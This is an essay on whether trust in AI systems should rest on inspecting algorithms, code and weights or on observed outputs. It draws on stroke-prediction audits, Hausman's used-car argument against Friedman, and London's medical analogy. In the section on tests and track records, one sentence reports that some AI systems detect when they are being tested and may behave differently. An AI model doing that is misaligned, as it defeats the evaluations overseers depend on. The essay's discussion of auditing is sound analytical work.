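# Whether reliance on AI systems should rest on inspecting their algorithms and code or on observing their outputs

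## What it means to inspect a system and to observe it

People rely on an AI system when they act on its output without working out the answer themselves. Two kinds of evidence can help them decide whether to do so. One comes from inspection, which means studying how the system works by examining its algorithm, its code, the numbers stored inside it and its internal activity. The other, output evidence, comes from observing how the system responds to inputs, in tests or in use. Engineers, doctors, regulators and philosophers disagree about how much each kind should count and whether enough of one makes the other unnecessary.

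A hospital faces this question when it considers using a program that predicts how stroke patients will fare. Doctors enter what they know when the patient arrives, and the program returns the probability that the patient will be dead or dependent on others six months later. Doctors and families may make plans based on that probability long before anyone can check it.

For output evidence, the hospital would look at how such predictions turned out for other patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built models of this sort from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 facts about each patient, such as age, level of consciousness and blood pressure. Liu and Yang trained them on patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 and tested them on those who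 entered later. The usual score is the C statistic, which is the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These models scored between 0.789 and 0.794, with almost no difference between logistic regression, an old statistical method whose terms a doctor can read, and a neural network. Because the C statistic measures only ranking, halving every predicted risk would not change it, so the hospital would also want to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.

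Inspection gives the hospital another kind of evidence. A team at University Hospital Zurich, in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (2025), reported both kinds for one model, which uses brain scans and clinical data to predict whether a patient will be living independently after three months. On 407 patients, it scored 0.81 on the same scale. The team also found that independence before the stroke and severity on admission influenced the predictions most, and maps of the influential parts of the scans highlighted regions of the frontal lobe that doctors already associate with age. A neurologist can compare these findings with what she knows about strokes.

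Inspection and observation sometimes reveal the same fault. Suppose a model gives unconscious patients a lower risk than conscious ones. A doctor could discover this by reading the term for unconsciousness in a logistic regression, or by entering the same imaginary patient twice, once as conscious and once as unconscious. Liu and Yang put reversals of this kind into copies of their models as planted faults, which are defects inserted on purpose to measure how often auditors find them. But neither method shows whether unconscious patients really do worse, because the hospital needs data on patients to learn that.

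Output evidence can come from tests or from real use. A system's track record is its observed successes and failures in real use. Test results and a track record can differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in testing and those it receives in use. For example, a stroke model that did well on patients from 1996 is now applied to patients who receive treatments that did not exist then. Some recent AI systems can also detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

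### Algorithms, code and weights

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a person or machine to carry out step by step. Source code is the text in which programmers write an algorithm down for a computer, and the same algorithm can take many forms in code. Here is a made-up rule for deciding loan applications, in ten lines of the language Python:

```
def decide(income, debt, years_employed, defaults, amount):
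    if defaults > 0:
        return "refuse"
    if years_employed < 1:
        return "refuse"
    if debt + amount > 4 * income:
        return "refuse"
    if amount > 50000:
        return "refer to a person"
    return "approve"
```

A reader can predict what this program will do with any applicant. If someone earns 30,000, owes 20,000 and asks for 90,000, she passes the first three checks and the program refers her application to a person. If she had asked for 110,000, the program would have refused her. The reader can also establish facts about all applicants, such as that nobody with a past default gets approved, and can spot probable mistakes, such as the refusal of a shopkeeper with twenty years in business whose file shows no employer. Reading the program can't establish whether the approved applicants will repay, because that depends on the applicants.

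Neural networks divide the work differently. Programmers write the arithmetic, and a process of training supplies the numbers that go into it. The small networks in Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, which predict death after a bleed around the brain from simulated patient data, make this easy to see. The smallest takes 11 inputs, x₁ to x₁₁, and passes them through eight intermediate units:

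score = b + Σⱼ vⱼ · tanh(cⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Each unit multiplies every input by a separate number, adds the results and a constant, and uses the function tanh to convert the total to a value between −1 and 1. The network then multiplies each of the eight units' results by another number, adds the products and a final constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The formula needs 105 numbers: 88 multipliers for the inputs, eight constants and eight multipliers for the units, and the final constant. These numbers, called weights, are learned in training and determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The eight intermediate results are called activations. The network computes them while processing one input, so they change from patient to patient while the weights stay the same.

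Someone who has the formula without the 105 numbers does not know whether the network gives older patients a higher or lower risk. They would not learn this from the training code either. That code sets the weights, typically by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the errors on a set of examples, so running it on different examples produces a different network.

Having the weights helps, but people cannot read them as they read the loan rule, because no single weight has a meaning by itself. Liu and Yang shuffled the order of the hidden units in two of their 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half the units. This changed every weight but not the function each network computes. The order in which the units are summed does not affect the output, and because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign coming out of a unit cancels the effect of flipping all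 the signs going into it.

Large language models also consist of a short program and a great many numbers. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line script that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithmic content and that "everything else is just efficiency." His model has 4,192 weights, according to the news digest xskill, and after about a minute of training on a laptop it makes up plausible names. The same 200 lines, given a list of chemical compounds, would produce a model that makes up compounds. A fuller system by Karpathy, which includes a web page for chatting, takes around 8,000 lines, as Willison notes in *nanochat*. A programmer could read those in days. Commercial models have billions of weights, and a person reading one weight per second would need almost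 32 years for each billion and would still have no idea how the model answers a question about tax.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, first released the code of its recommendation system in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the code did not specify how to rank posts. Models learned that from records of users' behaviour, and the company could not release the models or the records without violating users' privacy. Narayanan added that two models trained on the same data by different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained by the same algorithm on different data. X published a new version of the code in January 2026, but Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz told Engadget that researchers lacked the model needed to run it (*X's 'open source' algorithm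 isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

A much fuller release in August 2026 included the production training code and the hand-set coefficients for ranking posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists 0.5 for a like and −234 for a complaint. These coefficients multiply the network's estimates of how likely a particular viewer is to like the post or complain about it, as the developers had to explain after many readers concluded that one complaint cancels 468 likes. A complaint is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so the chance of a complaint typically subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds. The estimates come from the network's weights, and *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live weights among the things X held back.

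### Creel's three kinds of transparency

"Knowing how a program works" can mean several things, even when nothing about the program is kept secret. The philosopher Creel distinguishes three meanings in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the program as a whole carries out. Scientists often lack it for climate models, which they build over years from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They make the parts fit together with local patches that have no basis in theory. These patches may change what the whole model computes, so a tidy description of its algorithm may no longer be accurate.

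Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that the field had not known about. They understood the intended algorithm well, but they first noticed that the code did not quite carry it out when they compared the outputs.

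Run transparency is knowledge of a single run on specific hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons and corrupt the measurements, even when the algorithm is right and the code implements it faithfully. Similarly, a hospital ward computer might pass on blood pressures in the wrong unit.

Creel holds that a person can have any of the three without the others. She argues, against a suggestion by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that tracing a program's steps often does not yield an understanding of its algorithm. An observer who has the weights of a small neural network can follow every unit's response to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly. Creel also points out that a learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one that the system ends up with. For most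 neural networks, experts understand the first well and the second poorly. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers use "opacity" for a property of the system and others for the situation of the person facing it. The loan rule is opaque to someone who has never seen a program, but Creel sets such cases aside and deals only with systems that are opaque even to skilled people.

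### Kinds of access

How much of a system an outsider can study depends on the access the developer gives. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take most of their vocabulary from software testing. Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and see outputs, as when a hospital uses the stroke program through a web page. White-box access lets them examine and alter a model's weights and activations, including by training the model further to see what emerges. Grey-box access covers the range between the two, where the developer reveals some of the internal numbers, such as the probabilities behind each output. A developer can also let auditors run any analysis they like on its own servers without letting them copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

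Casper and colleagues also introduce "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about how people built and use a system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Access to the weights does not automatically include it. Liu and Yang write in *Computation, not weight access* that hospitals increasingly receive models without the training data, and they simulate one way this could matter. If families take some patients home to die and nobody records the deaths, a model trained on the records will underestimate such patients' risk of death. Testing the model against the same records would not expose the error, but someone who knew how the hospital collected them might well suspect it.

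*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently, to cover the source code and training procedure as well as the weights, but typically not the training data. It ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch. Because definitions differ, an auditor who reports "white-box access" may or may not have seen the code. The classes of access also don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of evidence. Black-box access yields only output evidence, white-box access allows both kinds, and outside-the-box material can include both, since source code can be inspected, while a developer's test results are output evidence that someone else gathered.

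### Relevant, necessary, sufficient

People who disagree about inspection often conflate three separate questions: whether it is relevant, necessary or sufficient. Inspection is relevant if its findings could give someone good reason to rely on a system more or less than the output evidence alone would warrant. It is necessary if no amount of output evidence could justify reliance without it, and sufficient if it could justify reliance without any output evidence.

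Suppose the hospital's stroke program has tested well, but an engineer reading the code finds that it enters a zero whenever a blood pressure is missing. The hospital now has a reason to trust the program less for patients without a reading. Inspection was therefore relevant, but this doesn't show that it was necessary, because a test on enough patients with missing readings could have exposed the same fault. After the engineer corrects the line, the hospital still has only its test results to show that the predictions come true.

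The same questions apply to evidence from outputs, and the answers may depend on the stakes. A hospital might accept a record of a few hundred patients for a program that helps plan beds, but not for one that influences whether doctors continue treatment.

Many of the best-known claims in the debate address only necessity or only sufficiency. Reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process, bears on whether inspection is necessary. So does Humphreys's advice to stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed. Creel quotes this advice in order to reject it, but she grants that a system's record of success will matter in evaluating it, so she and Humphreys do not disagree about the relevance of output evidence. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, address the sufficiency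 of inspection by asking whether opening a black box would ever be enough. Casper and colleagues address the sufficiency of output evidence, arguing that rigorous audits need more than black-box access.

Claiming that one kind of evidence is better than the other does not answer any of the three questions. While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if it is true, source code may still be useful evidence, and the claim does not cover access to the model's weights.

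## Hausman's argument for looking under the hood

The best-known short argument that inspection is relevant comes from the philosophy of economics. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published it in 1992 in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, an essay of a few pages that mentions computer programs in one sentence. He was answering Milton Friedman, who argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. People who would judge an AI system by its results alone take much the same view.

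### Friedman's test

Economists often assume that a firm maximises its profits by working out what one more unit of output would cost and what it would bring in. When researchers asked businessmen how they set their prices, many described something much cruder, and critics concluded that the theory was wrong. Friedman replied that asking businessmen for their reasons was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds how they had lived so long. Economists use the theory to predict prices and quantities in markets, he argued, so only prices and quantities could count against it.

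Friedman held this view because no theory can describe everything. A complete account of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes. Anyone who wants more realism therefore has to decide which omissions matter, and Friedman thought only testing a theory's predictions could settle that. He gave the example of the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, t is the time and g is about 32 feet per second per second. Strictly, the formula holds in a vacuum, whereas air at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. Nobody can tell from the number 15 alone whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. Dropping objects from a roof shows that it is close enough for a ball but not for a feather.

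A false assumption can therefore be harmless. Expert billiard players do not solve equations before each shot, but a theory that assumes they do will predict their shots well, because they would not be experts unless they somehow reached nearly the same result. Friedman concluded that checking whether assumptions are realistic is not a separate test of a theory. If the theory predicts well enough for the purpose, its assumptions are good enough.

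### The used car

Hausman grants, for the sake of argument, that correct predictions in a limited field are all that anyone wants from a theory. He then reconstructs the reasoning that he thinks economists have found persuasive, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A good theory correctly predicts the things it is meant to explain.
2. Therefore, the only way to test a theory is to see whether it correctly predicts those things.
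3. Therefore, nothing else about the theory matters when we judge it, and that includes how realistic its assumptions are.

Hausman suggests that the same reasoning could lead someone to buy a bad used car. A good used car is safe, economical and comfortable to drive, so the buyer would conclude that the only way to test one is to drive it and check for these qualities. It would follow that nothing a mechanic might find under the hood matters.

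A buyer wants a car that drives well, but it doesn't follow that a road test is the only way to find out whether a particular car will. That would follow only if the test covered all the driving the car will ever do. Hausman agrees that if someone could easily check all of that driving, there would be no point in opening the hood. But a real road test lasts perhaps half an hour, and the buyer cares about the next several years. A mechanic who finds a badly corroded brake pipe has learned something about those years that a smooth road test did not reveal.

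Theories are in the same position, because people need them most where they do not yet know whether the predictions are right. The same is true of programs. Hausman writes that a program's success in a few instances "does not render study of its algorithm and code superfluous ..."

Hausman thinks inspection matters most in two situations. The first is a new use, such as crossing a desert in a car that has only been driven around town. The second is a breakdown, when the driver knows that the car has stopped but not why, or what to replace.

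Inspection also requires a competent inspector. Every part of a used car is worn, so a mechanic who only lists imperfections is not much help. Hausman asks for a sensible mechanic who can judge how well each part will do its own job, and who knows that a broken air conditioner does not matter in Alaska. Like Friedman, he accepts that a false assumption may be harmless. Friedman judged whether an assumption was harmless mainly from predictions about the things the theory is meant to explain, while Hausman would also use whatever else people can learn about the assumption, including what businessmen say in surveys.

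Hausman adds three qualifications, and the one about long track records matters most for AI. If a friend's old Mustang has run without trouble for seven years, a buyer already knows a lot about it. The more we know about how something has performed, he says, the less important it is to examine the parts separately, although he still recommends doing so before a new use or after a breakdown. He also concedes that theories don't wear out as cars do, but they can still fail unexpectedly because economists often don't know where they stop holding. Finally, he notes that a road test is easier to interpret than a statistical study of an economy, which gives economists more reason than drivers to look under the hood. AI systems vary in how easily their outputs can be checked. A user can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day, but the hospital with the stroke program has to wait six months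 and then find the patients.

### Did Friedman make this mistake?

In *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay and What It Tells Us*, Deichsel and Pyka (2009) accuse Hausman of attacking a straw man. They point out that Friedman did ask whether assumptions were good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, which is almost exactly what Hausman recommends. They add that realistic assumptions are neither necessary for a good theory, because every theory simplifies, nor sufficient, because more realism does not automatically improve a theory.

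Hausman says he is addressing an argument that economists have found persuasive, not what Friedman really meant. He can also accept that realism is neither necessary nor sufficient, since he claims only that it is relevant. Deichsel and Pyka think it is hard to tell whether an approximation is good enough before seeing the predictions succeed or fail, and this point remains in dispute.

Yet one of Friedman's own examples suggests that it is sometimes possible. He expected economists to predict the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices fairly well by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical goods and cannot influence the price. The same assumption would have misled them about price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors with rising costs and a fixed price would have made fewer cigarettes, but the real companies made many more,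 presumably to protect their brands and market shares. Friedman remarks that economists would doubtless have recognised the problem in advance. If so, it would have been because they knew how the real companies differed from the firms in the model.

Friedman's later career provides a more important case. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. According to the usual history, many economists believed that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Friedman argued that this tradeoff would not last. His argument relied on what workers believe. When a government expands the money supply, people spend more and employers hire more workers at the going wage. Prices rise too, but the workers agreed to their wages expecting stable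 prices, and they take time to notice that their pay buys less. Once they notice, they demand higher wages, and unemployment climbs back to where it was while inflation stays high. In the recession of 1973–75, unemployment and inflation rose together.

Picchio observes in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that a defender of the Phillips curve could have used Friedman's 1953 essay against him. The curve had successfully predicted what economists wanted it to predict, and Friedman's complaint that it ignored workers' expectations was about its assumptions. The case also fits Hausman's point about new uses, because governments were starting to act on a pattern that economists had previously only observed.

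Picchio acknowledges that historians disagree about how many economists in the 1960s believed in the bargain. More importantly, we cannot tell from one famous success how often people who examine assumptions predict failures that never happen. The businessmen's answers had also cast doubt on profit maximisation, but Friedman maintained that the theory had kept working in countless applications.

### Conclusions that nobody can test

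Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, criticised Friedman on different grounds in a short 1963 comment. He broke the theory of the firm into three statements: businessmen want to maximise their profits, they can and do make the calculations this requires, and prices and quantities in the market settle where they maximise firms' profits. Simon took Friedman to be saying that the two statements about businessmen could be false as long as the one about the market was true.

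Simon objected that nobody had ever observed the statement about the market to be true, and he could not imagine how anyone would. To check whether a firm was charging the most profitable price, an economist would first have to know that price, and economists are no better able to work it out than the firm is. Arguing that only firms that maximise profits survive does not help, because nobody can tell which firms maximise profits. Simon argued that if we have good reason to believe the statement about the market, it must be that the statement follows from true statements about businessmen and how their actions combine, which economists can test. He thought the evidence already showed that businessmen do not make the calculations, and he wanted economists to find out what they do instead and build a new theory on that.

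Hausman's car buyer has a small sample of what he wants to know about, and Simon's economist has none. Users of an AI system can be in either position. The ten-line loan program described earlier refuses everyone who has defaulted before, so the bank can't learn from its own records whether those people would have repaid. Unless the bank lends to some of them as an experiment, it has to defend the rule by testing the idea behind it, for example by checking in other lenders' records whether people who have defaulted once are more likely to default again.

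Simon also explained why theorists can use false assumptions. If real conditions are close enough to what a theory assumes, its conclusions will be approximately right. He called this the principle of continuity of approximation. This principle often fails for computer programs, because a program can be exactly right for one input and badly wrong for the next.

### A program that fails in 2030

Imagine a program that takes a date with a two-digit year, such as 14/03/26, and returns the day of the week. A tester tries 100 dates in 2026 and gets 100 correct answers. She wants to know whether the program will still work in 2030. Suppose that before the tests she thought it nine times as likely to keep working as to fail from 2030 onwards. Probability theory tells her how to update those odds:

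odds after the tests = odds before × P(100 passes if it keeps working) / P(100 passes if it fails from 2030)

A program that keeps working and one that fails only from 2030 are both certain to pass every test on a date in 2026, so the odds are still nine to one. A thousand more such tests would not change them. The tests do give her evidence about other faults. A program that got a random tenth of the dates in 2026 wrong, for instance, would have had only about one chance in 38,000 of passing all 100 tests.

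Then she opens the code and finds this line, in which `yy` is the two-digit year:

```
year = 2000 + yy if yy < 30 else 1900 + yy
```

The program reads every year from 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. If a user enters 01/01/30 to mean 2030, it will return Wednesday, the correct day for 1930, instead of Tuesday. The tester found this error by reading one line of code, and could not have found it by running any number of tests on dates in 2026.

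Microsoft Excel uses the same rule. By default, it reads the two-digit years 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, as Microsoft's *Change the date system, format, or two-digit year interpretation* explains. The Journal of Accountancy printed a question from a reader whose calculations of future values were right through row 7 of a spreadsheet and then stopped making sense, although every row used the same formula. The magazine replied that the formula was perfect, but that Excel had put the dates in rows 8 to 10 in the 1900s, which the reader would see by displaying the years with four digits. In this breakdown, the reader could tell from the results that something was wrong and where it started, but had to look at the numbers going into the formula to find out why.

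The tester could have found the fault without reading the code, since a single test on a date in 2030 would have exposed it, but she had no particular reason to try one until she saw the number 30 in the code. Finding this fault was also much easier than showing that the program has no others. To show that, she would have to understand the rest of the code and make sure that the computer actually ran the code she had read.

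### From theories to learned models

Mullins (2020), in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, compares the economists' dispute with the one over whether to use machine-learning models that people do not understand. Mullins says that Friedman talked about theories much as engineers talk about black-box models. Engineers trust such a model on data similar to its training data, and do not require the relationships it has learned to be real. Dubovik and Dmitriev, in *Artificial Intellect and Methodology of Economic Science*, see a similar parallel and think that Friedman's approach remains dominant, at least in a latent form. Pereira (2025) defends the approach openly in *Predictive economics*, citing Friedman to argue that accurate prediction is a proper scientific goal in its own right and that economists should not treat it as inferior to explanation.

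Hausman's point about sampling applies to these models. Even if each of the 25 facts in Liu and Yang's stroke models could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million possible combinations, far more than any trial could cover. The hospital also wants to know about future patients. Pereira accepts that predictive models can fail when conditions change, particularly when people adapt to a new policy, as workers did in Friedman's account of inflation. He also mentions retraining, a remedy that doesn't require looking inside the model and that let machine-learning forecasts adapt faster than traditional ones during the disruption caused by COVID-19. But retraining requires data from the new conditions, and people may rely on bad forecasts before forecasters have those data.

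Knowing what kind of model one has can give an earlier warning. Mullins suggests that practitioners should find Hausman's argument intuitive if they think about how models behave on unusual inputs, and contrasts polynomial formulas with decision trees. Suppose the patients in a study are between 40 and 80 years old, and the formula (age − 40)² ÷ 40 fits their percentage risk of death quite well. It gives an 80-year-old a risk of 40%, but a 110-year-old a risk of 122.5%, which is impossible. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups and typically gives each patient the average risk for their group. It would therefore treat the 110-year-old like the oldest patients in the study, which might be wrong but would at least give a possible percentage. The two models might score equally well on patients between 40 and 80, but someone who knows how each works can tell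 which is safer to use on older people.

Neural networks are a harder case, because Hausman's mechanic judges how well the parts of a car serve their separate purposes, and a neural network may have no such parts. Economic theories have them, because each assumption is a statement about the world that economists can check. The loan program has them too, because a reader can tell what each line is for. But nobody can read the weights of a neural network in that way. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, argue that the internal states of many learned models have no interpretation at all. Such a model produces what they call "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists in the world, and they do not expect cleaning up the data to produce one. If they are right, a mechanic who opened the hood would find nothing whose purpose he could name. Many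 researchers who study neural networks disagree, and look for patterns across many weights and activations that correspond to things people can recognise. Hausman's analogy cannot settle this disagreement, because it presupposes that the machine has recognisable parts.

Hausman's argument also assumes that there are competent mechanics. We trust mechanics partly because the cars they approve usually run and the faults they report are usually real. People who inspect learned models often depend on software that generates explanations of them. Mullins describes the worry that this only moves the problem, because someone who did not trust the model now has to trust the explanation software. Researchers can respond by testing the inspectors. They can plant faults in models, as Liu and Yang did, and count how many the inspectors find and how many false alarms they raise. Inspectors then earn trust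 in the same way that theories do on Friedman's view, by getting the right answers.

### How much the argument establishes

Hausman's argument refutes the claim that good results make inspection pointless. It requires only that past results are a sample of what we care about and that someone can learn about the rest by examining the system, not that we value understanding for its own sake. Mullins discusses the philosopher Julian Reiss's defence of Friedman's general approach. Reiss argues that a true model is worth more than a false one only if its truth brings some further benefit, such as more accurate predictions. Mullins replies that practitioners can accept this and still look for true assumptions, because finding them may be a good way to get accurate predictions. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, which concerns medicine, Grote likewise treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that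 it hinders practical aims, such as ensuring that models generalise.

Hausman's argument does not show that inspection is necessary. He says himself that a complete test would make it pointless and that a long record makes it less important. Showing that it is necessary requires a stronger premise, such as the one the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). Dijkstra considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which, so Dijkstra wanted all of them to be right. He concluded that nobody could convincingly demonstrate this without taking the circuit's structure into account, and that the same was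 true of programs.

That conclusion depends on requiring every answer to be correct. A hospital might accept a program that is right about 95 patients in 100, and it could get good evidence of that accuracy by testing the program on a sample of patients like those the hospital will treat. Reliabilists would add that the doctors need not understand the program.

Nor does the argument show that inspection is sufficient. Hausman never suggests buying a car without driving it.

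## The case for relying on observed performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, although its mechanism remains uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that hospitals should choose AI systems for their proven accuracy and not insist on being able to explain them. Friedman similarly judged economic theories by their predictions, but London's argument rests on how little anyone knows about the human body.

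London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows the forces on a bridge and the strength of its materials well enough to predict whether a design will stand and explain why. Medical theories are much less complete, so a trial in which a treatment worked is often better evidence than any theory of why it should. London finds the same idea in Aristotle, who observed that people who know from experience what keeps patients healthy can do better than those who know only the theory.

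Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In a trial of beta-carotene, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

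These cases show that a convincing account of how something works is not enough to justify relying on it, though such accounts can still be useful. Theories about disease help researchers choose which compounds to develop, and compounds picked at random would presumably fail even more often than nine times in ten. London could accept this, since he objects to ranking explanation above testing and to demanding explanations everywhere.

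London also points out that demanding interpretability can lead to deaths. Suppose that 100 patients in 10,000 have a tumour. A program that nobody can interpret finds 92 of the tumours, and a readable program with the same number of false alarms finds 85. A hospital that prefers the readable program will miss seven more tumours, and London considers that preference lethal unless patients get something in return. The difference in accuracy is not always this large. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression did almost exactly as well as a neural network.

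London wants regulators to treat AI systems much as they treat drugs. They approve a drug for particular conditions, and he wants them to limit a program to particular tasks. Developers would first test the program on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in trials on new patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy as medicine changes. This is harder than with drugs because a pill keeps the same composition for decades, while a developer can update a program overnight and leave regulators with trial results for the old version.

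Critics of opaque models often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than its rivals, but it rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, asthmatics could have died. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

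London replies that the network correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who would die under the usual treatment. Nobody had tested it as a guide to who needed treatment, so nobody should have used it for that. This is a good reply, but it relies on someone noticing the difference between the two uses. A trial could have revealed the difference, at some risk to its patients. Looking at what the model had learned about asthma revealed it without risk to anyone. Entering the same imaginary patient twice, once with asthma and once without, would also have revealed it safely.

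### Trusting doctors without examining their brains

Doctors' judgments are often opaque too. When a patient has several illnesses and resembles nobody in the published trials, a doctor draws on experience she may be unable to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. She can usually give reasons if asked, but London notes that people can invent reasons afterwards that had nothing to do with the decision. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, adds the example of people who bet on chess experts because of their past results, without being able to follow the experts' thinking.

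One objection is that patients know more about doctors than how well their treatments work. They also know that doctors went to medical school and hold licences they can lose. A defender of output evidence can answer that exams and disciplinary records also concern what doctors do, and that licensing boards don't examine doctors' brains. But medical school is a fact about how someone became a doctor. If it counts in her favour, facts about how developers trained a model should count too.

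A harder objection is that the same test score justifies less confidence in a neural network than in a person. A medical exam covers a tiny part of medicine, and we trust the people who pass it because we know a great deal about people in general. We know, for example, that someone who can describe the treatment of pneumonia will also notice that the patient in front of her is a child. We have no such background knowledge about neural networks. Shen mentions one that used the presence of a spoon to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce, because many of the pictures with that label contained spoons. A person who did equally well on those pictures would not have been relying on the spoons.

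People start out knowing less about a program than about a doctor, but they can test the program much more thoroughly. A hospital can run it on 10,000 cases overnight, then change one detail in each and run them all again. A doctor would tire, and she would remember the first round. People also need more evidence about the program, because a doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients, while a program's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it.

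### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is a general account of why a track record can justify a belief. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies it to algorithms as computational reliabilism, and contrasts two views of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the internalist view, someone must have shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person must have reasons to believe that it arrived that way. On the externalist view, which Durán holds, the person is justified if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time.

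By "reliable" he means that the algorithm tends to be right, not that it has a good record so far. This tendency would show over an appropriate range of cases if those cases came up. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people need signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, its connection with established scientific practice, and its acceptance by a community that has debated and tested it.

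Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to search for existing drugs that might help patients. It gathers findings from research papers and databases into a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases, genes and drugs. It suggested baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. An internalist would justify the suggestion by tracing the links, which show that baricitinib reduces inflammation and blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Someone following Durán would instead ask whether BenevolentAI is the kind of system that tends to make good suggestions of this sort. The table lists ways to find out.

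| Indicator | A way to check it for BenevolentAI | What the check draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance: validation | Hide some drugs already known to work for a disease and see whether the system finds them | Outputs |
| Technical performance: history of the methods | Find out which search method it uses and how well that method has worked in other programs | Design, and other systems' outputs |
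| Scientific practice: expert knowledge | Find out which chemists and physicians helped build it and what they decided | How people built it |
| Scientific practice: integration with existing knowledge | Compare the links in the knowledge graph with accepted biology | Inspection |
| Acceptance by a community | Read the published criticism and see whether laboratories and trials confirm its suggestions | Outputs, as other people judge them |

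The last check led to a correction when other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients whose immune systems were already weak. The researchers who had suggested the drug accepted this limitation, and further laboratory work supported its use in other patients.

As the right-hand column shows, several of these indicators are facts about design. Comparing a knowledge graph with accepted biology requires looking at the graph, even though Durán presents his view as an alternative to transparency that does not depend on revealing an algorithm's internal mechanisms. His account of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, also includes facts about design. He lists inadequate testing, poor error handling and the lack of any backup that could stop a software fault from causing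 a catastrophe as signs that the machine was unreliable. An engineer could have noticed that the backup was missing by studying the design before the machine treated anyone.

He could reply that inspection plays a different role in his view. The doctor who prescribes baricitinib does not need to know how the system reached that answer, as long as competent people built and checked the system. This reply defends his claim that users can be justified in relying on an output without tracing how the system reached it, but inspection still matters, and he agrees with Hausman about that.

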